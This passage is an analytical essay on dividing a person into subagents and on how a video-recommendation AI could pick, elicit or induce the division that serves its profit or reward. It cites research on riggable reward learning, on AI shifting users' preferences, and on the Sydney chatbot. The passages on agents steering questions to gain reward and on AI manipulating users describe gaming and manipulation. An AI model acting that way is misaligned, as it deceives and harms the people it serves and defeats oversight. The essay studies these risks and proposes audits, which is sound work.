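Options can be cloned as well as parts. Suppose seven parts of Ana vote for their favorite way to spend an evening. Four vote for guitar and three for studying, so guitar wins. If the ballot lists acoustic and electric guitar separately, the four guitar votes may split evenly, and studying would then win with three.

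Nicolaus Tideman's *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987) calls a set of candidates clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. It proposes that adding or removing a clone should never change whether the winner comes from that set. Under a voting rule that meets this standard, Ana plays one guitar or the other.

Under such a rule, a modeler could still change the result by splitting the three parts that want to study into five. In an election, five votes should usually beat four, and the voters are listed on the electoral roll. Tideman's criterion assumes such a list, so it can keep extra guitar options on the ballot from changing Ana's decision, but it doesn't address whether the modeler has counted too many parts.

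Research on training AI systems has so far mainly addressed the cloning of options. Developers often show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the replies. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding near-copies of some answers can substantially change the reward function that a standard method learns. The paper proposes giving an answer less weight the more it resembles others in the data.

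The same idea might work for parts. A part that wants money and a part that wants status could share a weight to the extent that their preferences are similar, which would avoid a sudden jump from one part to two. But how similar their preferences are depends on which choices we compare. The two parts agree about every choice between a paid, prestigious job and a nap, and disagree about nearly every choice between money and fame.

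### Where do the weights come from?

Dividing a part's weight among its clones solves the cloning problem only if the part started with the right weight. When money and status share work's weight of ½, splitting work further doesn't reduce the weight of rest. But the ½ came from counting work and rest as two parts and weighting them equally. If we start with money, status and rest as three equally weighted parts, work gets two-thirds of the weight, and dividing weights among clones later preserves that share.

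Behavior might supply the weights if one part at a time is in charge. Ana's choices then determine how often a part that ranks work first is in control, and we could use that frequency as the weight of work. Counting one such part as two doesn't change the frequency. But if parts that rank work first control eight of her Saturdays in ten, the compromise gives work eight hours in ten, so a helper who stepped in because Ana rests too little would recommend the life she already has.

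Under logarithmic pooling, Ana's choices don't even determine the weights of her parts. Suppose she works twice as often as she rests. She could have a work part with a work-to-rest ratio of 8:1 and a rest part with a ratio of 1:2, weighted equally. Or she could have the same rest part with a weight of two-thirds and a work part with a ratio of 32:1 and a weight of one-third. Both divisions predict a ratio of 2:1. If we use the weights as exponents in the Nash product, the first division gives work 5 of the ten hours and the second gives it 3⅓.

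We could ask Ana how much each part should count. If she says "equally," we still have to ask whether she was thinking of two parts or three.

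## Could an AI choose the division that supports the outcome it prefers?

So far, nobody who divided Ana's behavior into subagents had anything to gain from the result. Now suppose she uses a video app whose company earns most of its money from ads shown after eleven at night. An AI decides whether the next video plays automatically, and the company tells users that the AI gives them what they want. On a typical night, Ana opens the app at eleven, watches ten videos and is tired in the morning.

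The worry about such an AI can be put as an argument:

1. Several divisions of Ana fit everything the AI knows about her.
2. These divisions recommend different actions.
3. The AI, or the company that runs it, does better under some of these actions than under others.
4. Nothing besides the AI's own choice settles which division it uses.
5. So the AI can take the action that pays best, adopt a division that recommends it, and claim to serve what some part of Ana wants.

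If the argument is sound, the promise to serve Ana rules out only actions that no division fitting her behavior recommends. The argument applies even without a scheming AI. A company that tries several models of its users and keeps the most profitable one has also chosen a division by its results, even if no one there thinks in terms of subagents.

### Does the argument apply to the app?

A model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, gives the first premise clear support. Their user has an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. After each video, system 1 wants another with probability $p$, and then the user watches one without thinking about it. Otherwise system 2 decides. System 2 is interested for a while, and after each video it still wants more with probability $q$. A video is worth $\bar v$ to system 2 on average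 while the interest lasts and nothing afterward. Each video also costs $W$, the value of whatever the user could have been doing instead. If she opens the app at all, the expected number of videos $T$ and the expected worth $S$ of the session to system 2 are

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The left-hand term in each formula covers the videos she wants, and the right-hand term covers the extra ones that system 1 adds. Let $\bar v = 3$ and $W = 1$. Ana's ten videos then fit all of these readings:

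| Reading | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Worth of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pull ($q = 6/7$, $p = 3/4$) | 7 | 3 | $7 \times 2 - 3 = 11$ |
| Strong pull ($q = 3/4$, $p = 6/7$) | 4 | 6 | $4 \times 2 - 6 = 2$ |
| Strong pull that counts as a part's wish | 4 | 6, each worth 3 to system 1 | $10 \times 2 = 20$ |

The weak-pull and strong-pull readings have the values of $p$ and $q$ swapped. The length of a session depends on two independent waiting times, one set by $q$ and the other by $p$, so swapping the values doesn't change the probability of any session length. An AI that recorded only how long Ana watched could collect years of data without learning which reading is right.

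The last reading has the same numbers as the strong-pull reading but treats system 1 as a part with wishes of its own. Kleinberg and colleagues rule this out by assuming that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones. A company that profits from extra videos has a reason to assume the opposite.

The second premise holds for Ana too. Starting the next video automatically does little harm if the pull is weak. If it is strong, the AI should give her an easy way to stop after about four videos, unless the pull counts as a wish, in which case it should let them run. But this disagreement has limits. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit expects subagents to agree easily that it is better not to die a horrible death. No plausible division would support an app that kept Ana watching while she drove. The AI is free to choose mostly in everyday decisions, which are also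 the ones that make the company money.

Like the company, an assistant that nobody profits from can have a stake in which wish it attributes to Ana. If its designers reward it for satisfying that wish, it gets more reward by attributing one that is easy to satisfy, and keeping her entertained is easier than getting her to bed.

The fourth premise is the weakest, but some of the missing evidence is easy to get. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users after a session how worthwhile it was. They prove that, once sessions are long enough, a user's average benefit rises with session length if $q$ is larger than $p$ and falls if $p$ is larger. Enough honest answers would therefore distinguish a weak pull from a strong one. They wouldn't show whether a strong pull counts as anyone's wish, and a company that expects an unwelcome answer may not run the survey.

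Ana can delete the app, but this gives her only limited protection. Suppose she wants four videos, as in the strong-pull reading, and the company makes its videos harder and harder to stop watching. She still gets some benefit from a session as long as she watches fewer than eight extra videos on average. At eight extra, or twelve in total, her benefit is zero, and beyond that she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only this pull, the setting that maximizes viewing time leaves the user with zero benefit. In their model, the platform wants to make users happy but mistakes viewing time for happiness.

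The combination rule determines how far the conclusion applies. Under logarithmic pooling, the AI can attribute nearly any part to Ana and add others to cancel it out. If one part at a time is in charge, the AI can't claim that some part of her prefers videos to sleep unless she sometimes chooses videos over sleep. The AI has much more freedom if it may also pick the rule.

### Choosing among divisions that fit

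The simplest way for an AI to use this freedom is to choose, from the divisions that fit Ana's behavior, one that supports the outcome it prefers, without changing her or asking her anything. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) describe a person as a set of parts that share one picture of the world. "What the person wants" could then mean the output of the rule that combines the parts, what the individual parts want, or what the parts would agree on under a better rule.

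They argue that each of these targets can go wrong in a different way. An AI that follows the rule's output systematically neglects the parts that the rule neglects. One that serves the parts directly may override decisions the person has made. In their example, someone asks an AI to help choose a holiday with a partner. The AI simulates years of the person's inner dialogue and concludes that the person stays in the relationship only out of fear of living alone, so it books somewhere horrible to cause a breakup.

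Kulveit and Hadshar also discuss Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage. They argue that someone can interpret all of Sydney's behavior as aligned by picking a suitable definition of alignment and a suitable way of handling conflict within the person or company, though most people saw it as plainly misaligned and the paper doesn't claim that it was well aligned. The reporter presumably also wanted a shocking story that his peers would remember, and he got one. Microsoft wanted the chatbot to be engaging as well as inoffensive, and part of the company probably enjoyed the attention. Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that if an AI's designers have no explicit account of how it handles such conflicts, the result "can be pretty much anything."

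That seems too strong for an AI whose combination rule is already fixed. The Sydney example is also an interpretation after the fact, when it is easy to find a wish that matches what happened. But a company defending its app would likewise know what the AI had done and would only have to find a part of Ana that wanted it.

### Asking the part that gives the right answer

It may seem safer for the AI to ask Ana. In 2018, Kulveit distinguished four things that aligning an AI with a divided person could mean. Applied to the app, they look like this:

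| What the AI aligns with | What the app might do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What Ana does and approves of, without asking her | Play whatever she keeps watching | Only the outcome of her inner conflict has a voice |
| What she does and approves of, with questions | Ask if she wants another video | The wording and timing can affect which part answers |
| The whole of Ana, including how her parts settle conflicts | Train a large network to predict what she would want | If the network gives the parts more computing power, some may gain more than others |
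| Whatever she wants the AI to try to do | Work out her wishes about the app itself | There may be several stable answers, or none |

Kulveit warns that carefully crafted queries can give different subagents a voice, or very different amounts of power over the result. If the person is in inner conflict, the answers could be quite arbitrary, and the AI would have a lot of room to manipulate her. An AI can also do this without asking questions, by acting to draw a reaction from a particular part. For example, the app could pause in the middle of a story at midnight and treat Ana's tap on the screen as a statement of what she wants.

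Asking Ana at breakfast isn't neutral either. Kulveit notes that many alignment proposals deal only with the conscious part of the mind that narrates and rationalizes. If this part mostly keeps track of social rules, an AI that learns from it may learn society's values instead of the person's. When Ana says she ought to sleep more, she may be repeating what she thinks people are supposed to say.

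Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* how an AI could acquire a motive to choose its questions this way. In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success earns a reward of 10 if the goal is to become a banker and 1 if it is to become a doctor. The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor," so a child who wants the highest reward asks the mother. In Ana's case, the parents correspond to Ana at midnight, who wants another hour of videos, and Ana at breakfast, who wants to be in bed on time. Videos are easier to provide, so an AI that earns reward by satisfying the wish it learns about will ask at midnight.

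To define the problem exactly, let $h$ be the complete history of what the AI does and observes, including its questions and the answers. A learning process $\rho$ gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. If the AI follows policy $\pi$, the reward function it will end up with is, on average,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R.$$

Armstrong and colleagues call the process *riggable* if this average depends on the policy, either at the start or at some later point. They call it *uninfluenceable* if some fact about the world determines the probability of each reward function, and the history serves only as evidence about that fact. Whether the app's questions are a problem depends on how Ana's two answers are related:

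- If midnight Ana always says "videos" and breakfast Ana always says "bed," the process is riggable. The AI chooses the answer by choosing when to ask.
- If the two always agree, but the AI doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Both questions reveal the same fact.
- If each answer is a separate coin toss, the process is unriggable, because both questions have the same chance of producing each answer. It is still influenceable. On a day when the two would disagree, the timing of the question determines what the AI "learns," and no fact about that day could make both answers right.

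Riggable learning can lead to wasteful behavior. Suppose waking Ana at midnight to ask lowers the AI's reward by 1, whatever she wants. The AI will still wake her, even though it knows in advance what she will say, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is better than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable exactly when its reward functions can be relabeled so that the best policy under that process is certain to do worse than another policy according to every reward function the process might learn.

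They also trained simulated agents on a grid of twelve squares, with the parents, some money and a stethoscope in different places and a penalty of 0.1 per step. When only the mother would say "banker," the agent learned to visit her before collecting the money, scoring 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 under the same goal. When both parents would say "doctor," the agent learned not to ask either one. Until it asked, it gave each career half the weight, so it went for the money and counted this as 4.9. Under the goal both parents would have given it, it scored −0.1. In the app, the equivalent would be an AI that never raises the subject of bedtime because it predicts that Ana would then ask for an earlier one.

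The simulations show that an agent can learn to steer or avoid questions just by maximizing reward, without trying to deceive anyone. Armstrong and colleagues designed these learning processes to show what can go wrong, so we can't infer from them how common the problem is in real products.

### Changing Ana until the division fits

An AI could also change Ana herself. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone who asks an AI to help them be more productive at work. The AI finds that friends, family, sports and art compete with work for the person's attention, and that making the person stop caring about them could raise productivity. If it succeeds, the person's choices will then fit a description in which work comes first.

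Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which counts as −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure counts as 100. If the AI adds up Bob's evaluations at the time of each exposure, the total is 0 after two exposures and 100 after three, so an AI that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him.

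We might tell the AI to use only Bob's original preferences, which works if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the AI learns what he likes, the AI will keep him believing them, and will lead him back to them if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind, including a person's final preferences and the preferences they would have had without the AI. They find that each objective either permits influence that people might object to or is too cautious to be practical. For instance, one requires that Bob would rate the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind he could be in, and in his case only inaction meets that requirement.

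How we interpret the numbers also matters. Suppose Ana dreads guitar practice until someone gets her started, and then loves it. We can model her case with the same structure and values as Bob's conspiracy theories, but many people would be glad if an AI got her started. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure is sometimes not enough to determine what the AI should optimize. A company could therefore describe what it did to Ana as manipulation or as helping her discover something she enjoys, and either description would be consistent with the model.

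An AI that has changed Ana is harder to catch than one that only selected a division, if the auditor looks only at her present behavior. A person can settle into any of several rival self-conceptions, each of them stable. If Ana has become a contented night owl, a division that favors late-night videos will fit everything she now does and says. The auditor would need a record from before she had the app to see what happened.

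In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried something milder. They tried to make people conform to the preference models that developers assume, instead of changing the models. Developers rely on such a model when they fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of options, and the inferred rewards may be wrong if people don't behave as the model assumes.

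Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and then compared short stretches of driving. One model assumes that people prefer the stretch that collects more points. Another assumes that they prefer the stretch with less regret, measured here against the best possible decisions. A drive that picks up a coin but heads away from the goal may win by points and lose by regret. The researchers tried three ways of moving people toward a model:

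| Intervention | People per group | Shift toward points | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each stretch's points or regret | 39 for points, 43 for regret, 42 controls | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | Yes ($p < 0.01$) |
| Train people to use points or regret | 10 | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | Yes ($p < 0.01$) |
| Train them, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small ($p < 0.05$) | Not significant |

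The people who saw the figures weren't told to use them. In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered questions about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making." Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tried new wording in a version of the game that involved chance. They asked ten people which path they would prefer "to start with," hoping to move their answers toward a third model, which also counts how good a position the path leads to. The shift toward that model wasn't significant, but there was an unintended and significant shift toward the regret model.

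The samples were small. In the experiments with nine or ten people per group, each person made many judgments and the statistical tests compared individual judgments, so a few unusual participants could affect the results more than the $p$-values suggest. Wording alone had a weak effect that was hard to predict, while showing people figures or training them worked much more reliably.

These experiments are only partial evidence that someone could change a person until a favored division fits. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intended to change how people express their preferences, not what they value, and everyone in the game already knew how many points each thing was worth. Their aim was also benign. They wanted to learn more accurate rewards, and in most of the comparisons they did. But the people trained to count points gave answers that closely matched the points model, and the rewards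 inferred from those answers were still comparatively poor. So even when people's answers match a model, the rewards inferred from them may not reflect what those people want.

### What has anyone observed?

These researchers observed that people's stated preferences change when someone trains them or shows them figures, and sometimes when the question changes. They also observed simulated agents steering and avoiding questions. The claim that a commercial AI would do the same to the parts of a person is an inference from incentives. None of the researchers observed an AI compare several divisions of a real person and adopt the one that best supported the outcome it preferred.

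Some real products behave in ways that fit the inference. Carroll and colleagues point to chatbots that flatter their users and to recommendation systems that promote clickbait. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. But a system that only maximizes clicks would produce the same results without representing any parts of its users. To confirm the argument about divisions, researchers would have to find a system whose actions depend on how it divides people, and show that the division depends on what the system gains.

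### Taking the choice away from the AI

Someone could fix the division before the AI has a reason to influence it. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions to an AI. "Maximize the reward written in this envelope an hour ago" is safe from rigging if the AI follows it. "Maximize the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour" can be rigged, because the AI can write the reward itself. "Maximize the reward that would have been there in an hour if we hadn't turned you on" is also safe, because what the AI writes can't change what would have happened without it. For Ana, the instruction might be to follow what she would have said at breakfast if she had never installed the app.

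This prevents the AI from choosing whom to ask, but only because its designers have already chosen. In the simulations, Armstrong and colleagues took the mother's answer as correct. They also point out that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to get a great deal right in advance. A rule that nobody can revise may also lock in a mistake. If Ana installs the app during the worst month of her life, she may not want it to follow the wishes she had then forever.

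The designers of a commercial app also never get to choose a division without knowing the stakes, because the company knew that late-night viewing was profitable before it wrote any code.

The company could let another party, such as a regulator or Ana's doctor, fix the division. This helps only if that party has no similar stake. The maker of a sleep tracker, for example, would also have a part of Ana it prefers. But having no stake isn't enough. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a well-meaning browser plugin that reorders content for the user's benefit. If the plugin has data only on what users click and watch, it too will have to favor whatever keeps them watching. An outsider would need evidence that the company doesn't control, such as a survey the outsider conducts, and would still have to decide whether a strong pull counts as a wish.

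A more modest remedy is to require the AI to report how its verdict varies. For Ana's ten videos, it would have to report that the session is worth 20, 11 or 2, depending on the strength of the pull and on whether the pull counts as a wish. She could then see that the difference between 20 and 2 comes entirely from an assumption about whose satisfaction matters. But someone has to decide which divisions to list. If the AI reports that four of five readings support more videos, it may have reached that count by splitting one reading into several, much as splitting a part can give it more weight.

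An auditor could also test directly whether the stake influences the division. She would give the AI the same record of Ana's evenings twice, telling it once that the company earns money from each late video and once that it loses money. If the AI finds a playful part with a right to its evenings when the videos are profitable, and a harmful impulse when they are costly, then the stake has affected the division. Getting the same answer both times would be weaker evidence that the stake had no effect, because an AI that came to favor the playful part during training, when late videos always made money, might favor it in both cases.

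## Can a person's interests be judged without choosing one division?

A helper who picks one division of Ana needs a reason for it, and a helper with something to gain may pick badly. It would be safer not to pick one. Economists and AI researchers have suggested relying on Ana's choices alone, on conclusions that hold under every acceptable division, on different divisions for different purposes, or on norms for helpers instead of her preferences.

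### Using only her choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, judge a person's welfare without dividing her into subagents. Their rule ranks $x$ above $y$ if she never chooses $y$ while $x$ is available. The rule depends only on what she would choose in each situation, so two divisions that imply the same choices can't lead to different verdicts.

"Never" covers every condition that might affect her choice but that a helper should ignore, such as the time of day, the order of a list or which option is the default. A helper should consider hunger, because a meal benefits a hungry person more.

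The rule's rankings never form a cycle. Suppose it ranked guitar above studying, studying above sleeping in, and sleeping in above guitar. If we offer Ana all three, she has to choose one, but these rankings imply that she never chooses any of them while the other two are available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their rule ranks more pairs than any other rule that never ranks an available option above the one a person chose.

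Unfortunately, it often gives no ranking. Ana chooses studying over sleeping on at ten in the evening and reverses her choice at six, so the rule ranks neither above the other. It does little better with some of her other habits:

| What Ana does | Pairs that the rule ranks |
|---|---|
| Sets the alarm, then snoozes | 0 of 1 |
| Spends Saturdays on guitar or studying, and sleeps in or visits her parents only when she can do neither | 4 of 6 |
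| Keeps whichever of three electives she has | 0 of 3 |
| Works, rests and plays in the ratio 4:2:1 | 0 of 3 |

This assumes a helper should ignore whatever varies from one Saturday to the next. More data can remove rankings but not add them. If Ana sleeps in on just one Saturday in a thousand when she could have played guitar, the rule no longer ranks guitar above sleeping in.

Reversals like hers are common. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, describes an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which people chose a snack a week ahead and later got an unexpected chance to choose again. Of those who had chosen a healthy snack, 62 to 82 percent switched to an unhealthy one, depending on how hungry they were at each choice.

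Bernheim and Rangel work out when the rule gives a ranking for someone with Laibson's weights. With $\delta = 1$, let $U$ be the value of an option in the first period, calculated as usual, and let $W$ be its value if every period of delay, not just the first, multiplies a reward by $\beta$. The rule ranks $x$ above $y$ exactly when $W(x) > U(y)$.

Let studying be worth $s$, with $\beta = 0.6$ as before. In the evening, the benefit of studying is two periods away, so $U = 0.6s$ and $W = 0.36s$. The benefit of sleeping on is one period away, so its $U$ and $W$ are both 6. The rule ranks studying higher if $s$ is more than 16⅔ and sleeping on higher if $s$ is less than 10. Ana's $s$ is 15, so the rule ranks neither option higher. If $\beta$ were 0.95, this unranked range would run only from 10 to about 10.5. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule approaches the standard one as a person's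 inconsistencies shrink.

But even a small inconsistency matters when the reward is far away. Bernheim and Rangel warn that when each period is a day and $\beta$ is 0.95, the rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement. By their formula, a benefit a month away must be worth about 4.7 times as much as a pleasure today to rank higher under the rule, and a benefit a year away must be worth over a hundred million times as much. The factor grows because someone could spread the decision over many days, and each day's self would discount the future again.

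Gaps in preferences also matter for decisions that affect many people. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, points out that they can make many or even all ways of distributing goods *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no change would help one person without hurting another. Mandler argues that utilitarian methods can still give precise recommendations.

### Which choices should count?

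Bernheim and Rangel allow a helper to exclude some choices, which can only add rankings. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of a car because they looked for traffic on the wrong side. They misunderstood their options, so the helper can ignore that choice and look at what they do when they notice the traffic. Ana knows what the snooze button does, so this reason doesn't clearly apply to her.

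Asking her in advance which of her two choices should count won't satisfy anyone who trusts her six o'clock choice because she feels the warmth of the bed only then. They will distrust her answer because she doesn't feel that warmth when she gives it. Asking her which of her answers should count raises the same problem again, and this can continue without a natural end.

Ferreira would ask Ana at the time of the evaluation which of her past choices she would want herself to repeat. Her answer can add to what her choices show. In a study by Benjamin and colleagues that Ferreira cites, 929 people said what they would choose in various situations and what they would want themselves to choose, and the two answers differed in 28 percent of 7,302 cases. Ferreira intends the verdict to hold only for the time of the evaluation, so a helper who asks Ana at breakfast and again at midnight may get different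 verdicts.

Another option is to count only choices that settle everything at one moment, instead of in stages, but this has an odd result for Ana. Suppose she can use the app only if she gives up something this evening that she values at 1. She then has to choose this evening between using the app, which she values at $9 - 1 = 8$, and sleeping on without it, which she values at 6. The rule therefore ranks studying with this sacrifice above sleeping on. But it doesn't rank studying without the sacrifice above sleeping on, because Ana can also make that choice at six, when she picks sleep.

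Bernheim and Rangel show that when a person can shift spending freely between periods, this restriction makes her preferences at the first moment decisive, because her later selves can't choose what happened earlier and we have no evidence of what they would have chosen. Evening Ana's preferences take priority because she comes first, which is a strange reason to think she is right.

### Judging welfare with a model

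In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti argue that welfare judgments should be based on an explicit model of how a person chooses. One of their models, in *Categorize then choose*, describes people who sort options into categories before picking an option.

Suppose Ana sorts her evening plans into going out and staying in, and considers staying in only when she can't go out. She goes to a dull party without considering a film at home that she would have enjoyed more. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks the party above the film. If we know how she chooses, we can see that she never compared the two. Bernheim and Rangel could exclude her choice as a failure of attention, but they would first have to know that she hadn't considered the film.

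Rubinstein and Salant likewise assume that a person has underlying preferences that reflect her welfare, and that irrelevant details distort them. The economist has to specify how the distortion works. This brings back the inner rational agent that Infante and colleagues criticize. Rees-Jones (2024) reports in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* that researchers increasingly model both a person's welfare and the forces that lead to unwise decisions. These can include preferences that the researcher judges irrelevant to welfare, and Ana's wish to stay in bed could easily be one of them.

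I think Manzini and Mariotti are right that a helper can learn more with a good model. But a model of Ana may commit the helper to one way of dividing her into subagents. For example, her choices among studying, guitar and sleep fit both a dual-system model and a population of six selves, but only the dual-system model would lead a helper to recommend studying.

### What do all acceptable divisions agree on?

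A helper could consider every model that fits a person's behavior instead of committing to one. Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, explain a person's choices as compromises among conflicting preferences that she holds at the same time. They accept that her choices generally don't identify these preferences, so they describe all the sets of preferences that would explain the choices and use them to calculate bounds on how much a change helps or hurts her.

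To see how such bounds work, suppose Ana can get up, take one short snooze, or sleep until seven. Given only two of these options, she chooses getting up over either of the others, and the snooze over sleeping until seven. But given all three, she chooses the snooze, so no single ranking explains her choices.

A compromise among parts can explain it. Each part has a weight, and the weights add up to 100 percent. When there are three options, a part gives its favorite points equal to its weight, its second choice 0.6 times as many, and its last choice none. When there are two, it gives points equal to its weight to the one it prefers. Ana takes the option with the most points. How much of the weight belongs to parts that would rather get up than sleep until seven?

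| Divisions that we admit | Weight in favor of getting up |
|---|---|
| One part always prefers less sleep and the other always prefers more | Between 50 and 60 percent |
| The parts can have any rankings | Anything above 50 and below 100 percent |

In the first row, the part that prefers less sleep must have more than half of the weight, because Ana gets up when there are two options. It must also have less than 60 percent, because the short snooze gets 60 points from the two parts together and wins when there are three options. The part that prefers sleeping until seven therefore has more than 40 percent of the weight.

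The second row allows much less opposition. Here is one division that fits:

- 52 percent: get up, short snooze, sleep until seven
- 40 percent: short snooze, get up, sleep until seven
- 8 percent: short snooze, sleep until seven, get up

The short snooze beats getting up by 79.2 points to 76 when all three options are available, but parts with only 8 percent of the weight would rather sleep until seven than get up. A helper would get no useful answer about whether waking Ana at six would overrule a large part of her. The results also depend on the combination rule. If a second choice earned 0.75 times the weight, the range in the first row would be 50 to 75 percent.

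Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, show how much it matters which divisions are allowed. They study rules for combining the parts' rankings, such as the points system above, under which an option Ana chooses stays chosen if one part ranks it higher and nothing else changes. They prove that a typical rule of this kind can explain any choices if the parts can have any rankings and weights. Allowing only two parts rules out some behavior. With three options, two parts can explain a taste for compromise, but not picking A over B, B over C, and C over A.

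Getting a narrower range requires assuming more about the parts. Adding a division to the list can widen the range but never narrow it, so someone who dislikes a firm conclusion can undo it by adding one more.

Bernheim and Rangel also object to judging welfare by unanimity among a person's conflicting preferences, which they report Green and Hojman propose. If Ana always picks guitar over studying and has no inconsistencies, standard economics concludes that guitar is better for her. But parts with 60 percent of the weight might favor guitar while the others favor studying, and if we admit this division, the unanimity test no longer supports guitar. Under logarithmic pooling, whether the parts agree also depends on how we split her.

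### Different divisions for different purposes

Some AI alignment researchers see nothing wrong with having many divisions. Even a thermostat has several correct descriptions, and we use whichever suits the job. On this view, an AI meant to help Ana should keep many partial descriptions of her, including some without subagents, and learn to combine them when deciding how to help her.

A skeptic might say that this is talk of subagents under another name, since we could replace "two models of Ana give different advice" with "Ana has two conflicting preferences." Defenders of the view can accept the rewording and still deny that every preference is a subagent. Suppose Ana could divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. She wants to save people and also doesn't want to kill anyone, but these preferences don't bargain with each other, for instance by agreeing to divert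 every second trolley. She behaves more like a group of subagents when she hides her phone from herself or promises herself a coffee for finishing a chapter. We might describe such behavior using a few dozen distinct parts, while an AI might use thousands of overlapping descriptions.

This seems right to me, and it removes the need to find the one true list of parts. But it leaves open what a helper should do when the descriptions disagree. We might describe Ana as wanting to be healthy, or as wanting her organs to keep working as they do now. Under either description, a helper would recommend the same breakfast. If a surgeon could one day offer her an artificial heart that works better than her own, the helper's advice would depend on which description they used.

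The helper could invent cases like this one and ask Ana about them until only one description is left. That would settle some disagreements, but people often give inconsistent answers about unfamiliar cases.

Someone also has to choose the purpose of a description. If the purpose is to predict what Ana does, the best description may be about neurons and not mention wants. If it is to help her, we need to know what counts as help. A tutor can divide her into a student and a set of distractions, while a sleep doctor can divide her into a tired body and a set of bad habits. At six o'clock, the tutor would wake her and the doctor might let her sleep. Both divisions are useful for their purposes, but Ana's helper can't use either one to decide which purpose to adopt.

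### Norms instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale. Ana may have good reasons to study and good reasons to rest, but no fixed rate for trading one off against the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that it's unclear what it would mean to align an AI with one person's preferences when these change or conflict across contexts.

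They propose aligning an AI system with norms that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and want everyone with a relevant stake to negotiate these norms. They offer this as a research agenda, without claiming to have a decisive argument for it.

The proposal works well for narrow roles. A good alarm clock rings at the time Ana set and stops when she presses the button. Nobody has to know whether a part of her wants to sleep, or which part. A norm for video apps might require them to stop after each video unless the user has asked for more. This would also prevent the company from picking whichever division supports autoplay, because the app would no longer act on a theory of what Ana wants.

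The role of a general assistant is harder. Suppose Ana tells her assistant at ten in the evening, "Don't let me snooze, whatever I say," and at six the next morning she says, "I've changed my mind." A norm of following the latest instruction favors her morning self, while one of keeping promises favors her evening self. The assistant could also make her walk to the kitchen before it accepts a change of plan, but this makes it harder for her to go back to sleep, so it isn't neutral either.

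The negotiation raises the same question, because Ana would have to speak at a particular time of day and in a particular state of mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want norms that promote mutual benefit and limit harm, but whether overruling Ana at six harms her depends on whether it frustrates a part of her or corrects a mistake.

Still, a norm can specify what to do without settling that question, much as contract law enforces promises without a theory of the self. People can know the norm in advance, argue about it and change it. Ana could accept an assistant that honors promises she makes in the evening without believing that her evening self is the real one. So for broad roles, norms still involve a choice between her selves, but people can make it openly, before an AI has a reason to favor one of them.

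### How much advice does each approach give?

The more advice an approach gives, the more someone usually has to settle beforehand:

| Approach | What someone has to settle first | Advice about the snooze button |
|---|---|---|
| Use only her choices | Which conditions to ignore and which choices to exclude | None if both of her choices count |
| Keep what all acceptable divisions agree on | Which parts and combination rules are acceptable | A range, which may be too wide to use |
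| Use divisions as tools | The purpose | Clear for each purpose, but different purposes give different advice |
| Follow the norms of a role | The role, and who negotiates its norms | Clear for an alarm clock, disputed for an assistant |

All four approaches can help in cases where nearly everything in Ana points the same way, as with the horrible death in Kulveit's example.

But even this agreement doesn't follow from her behavior alone. With logarithmic pooling, a modeler can usually give her a part that wants a horrible death, just as they could give her a part devoted to the accordion. We exclude such a part because of what we know about people, or because we think a helper should ignore it.

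The agreement also weakens quickly when death is only a small risk. Suppose two parts of Ana both value a horrible death at minus one million, but one values a drive to band practice at 5 and the other at 1. The first accepts any risk of death below five in a million, and the second only a risk below one in a million. If the risk is two in a million, they disagree about whether she should go, even though they agree on how bad death would be.

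A person's possible subagents agree more often when a helper can find new options. If Ana's tutor moved the exam back by a week, she could sleep past six today and still get her studying done. Her evening and morning selves would probably both welcome that, and so would her deliberative and impulsive parts, or a single Ana who is merely groggy. The helper wouldn't need to know which of these descriptions are true.
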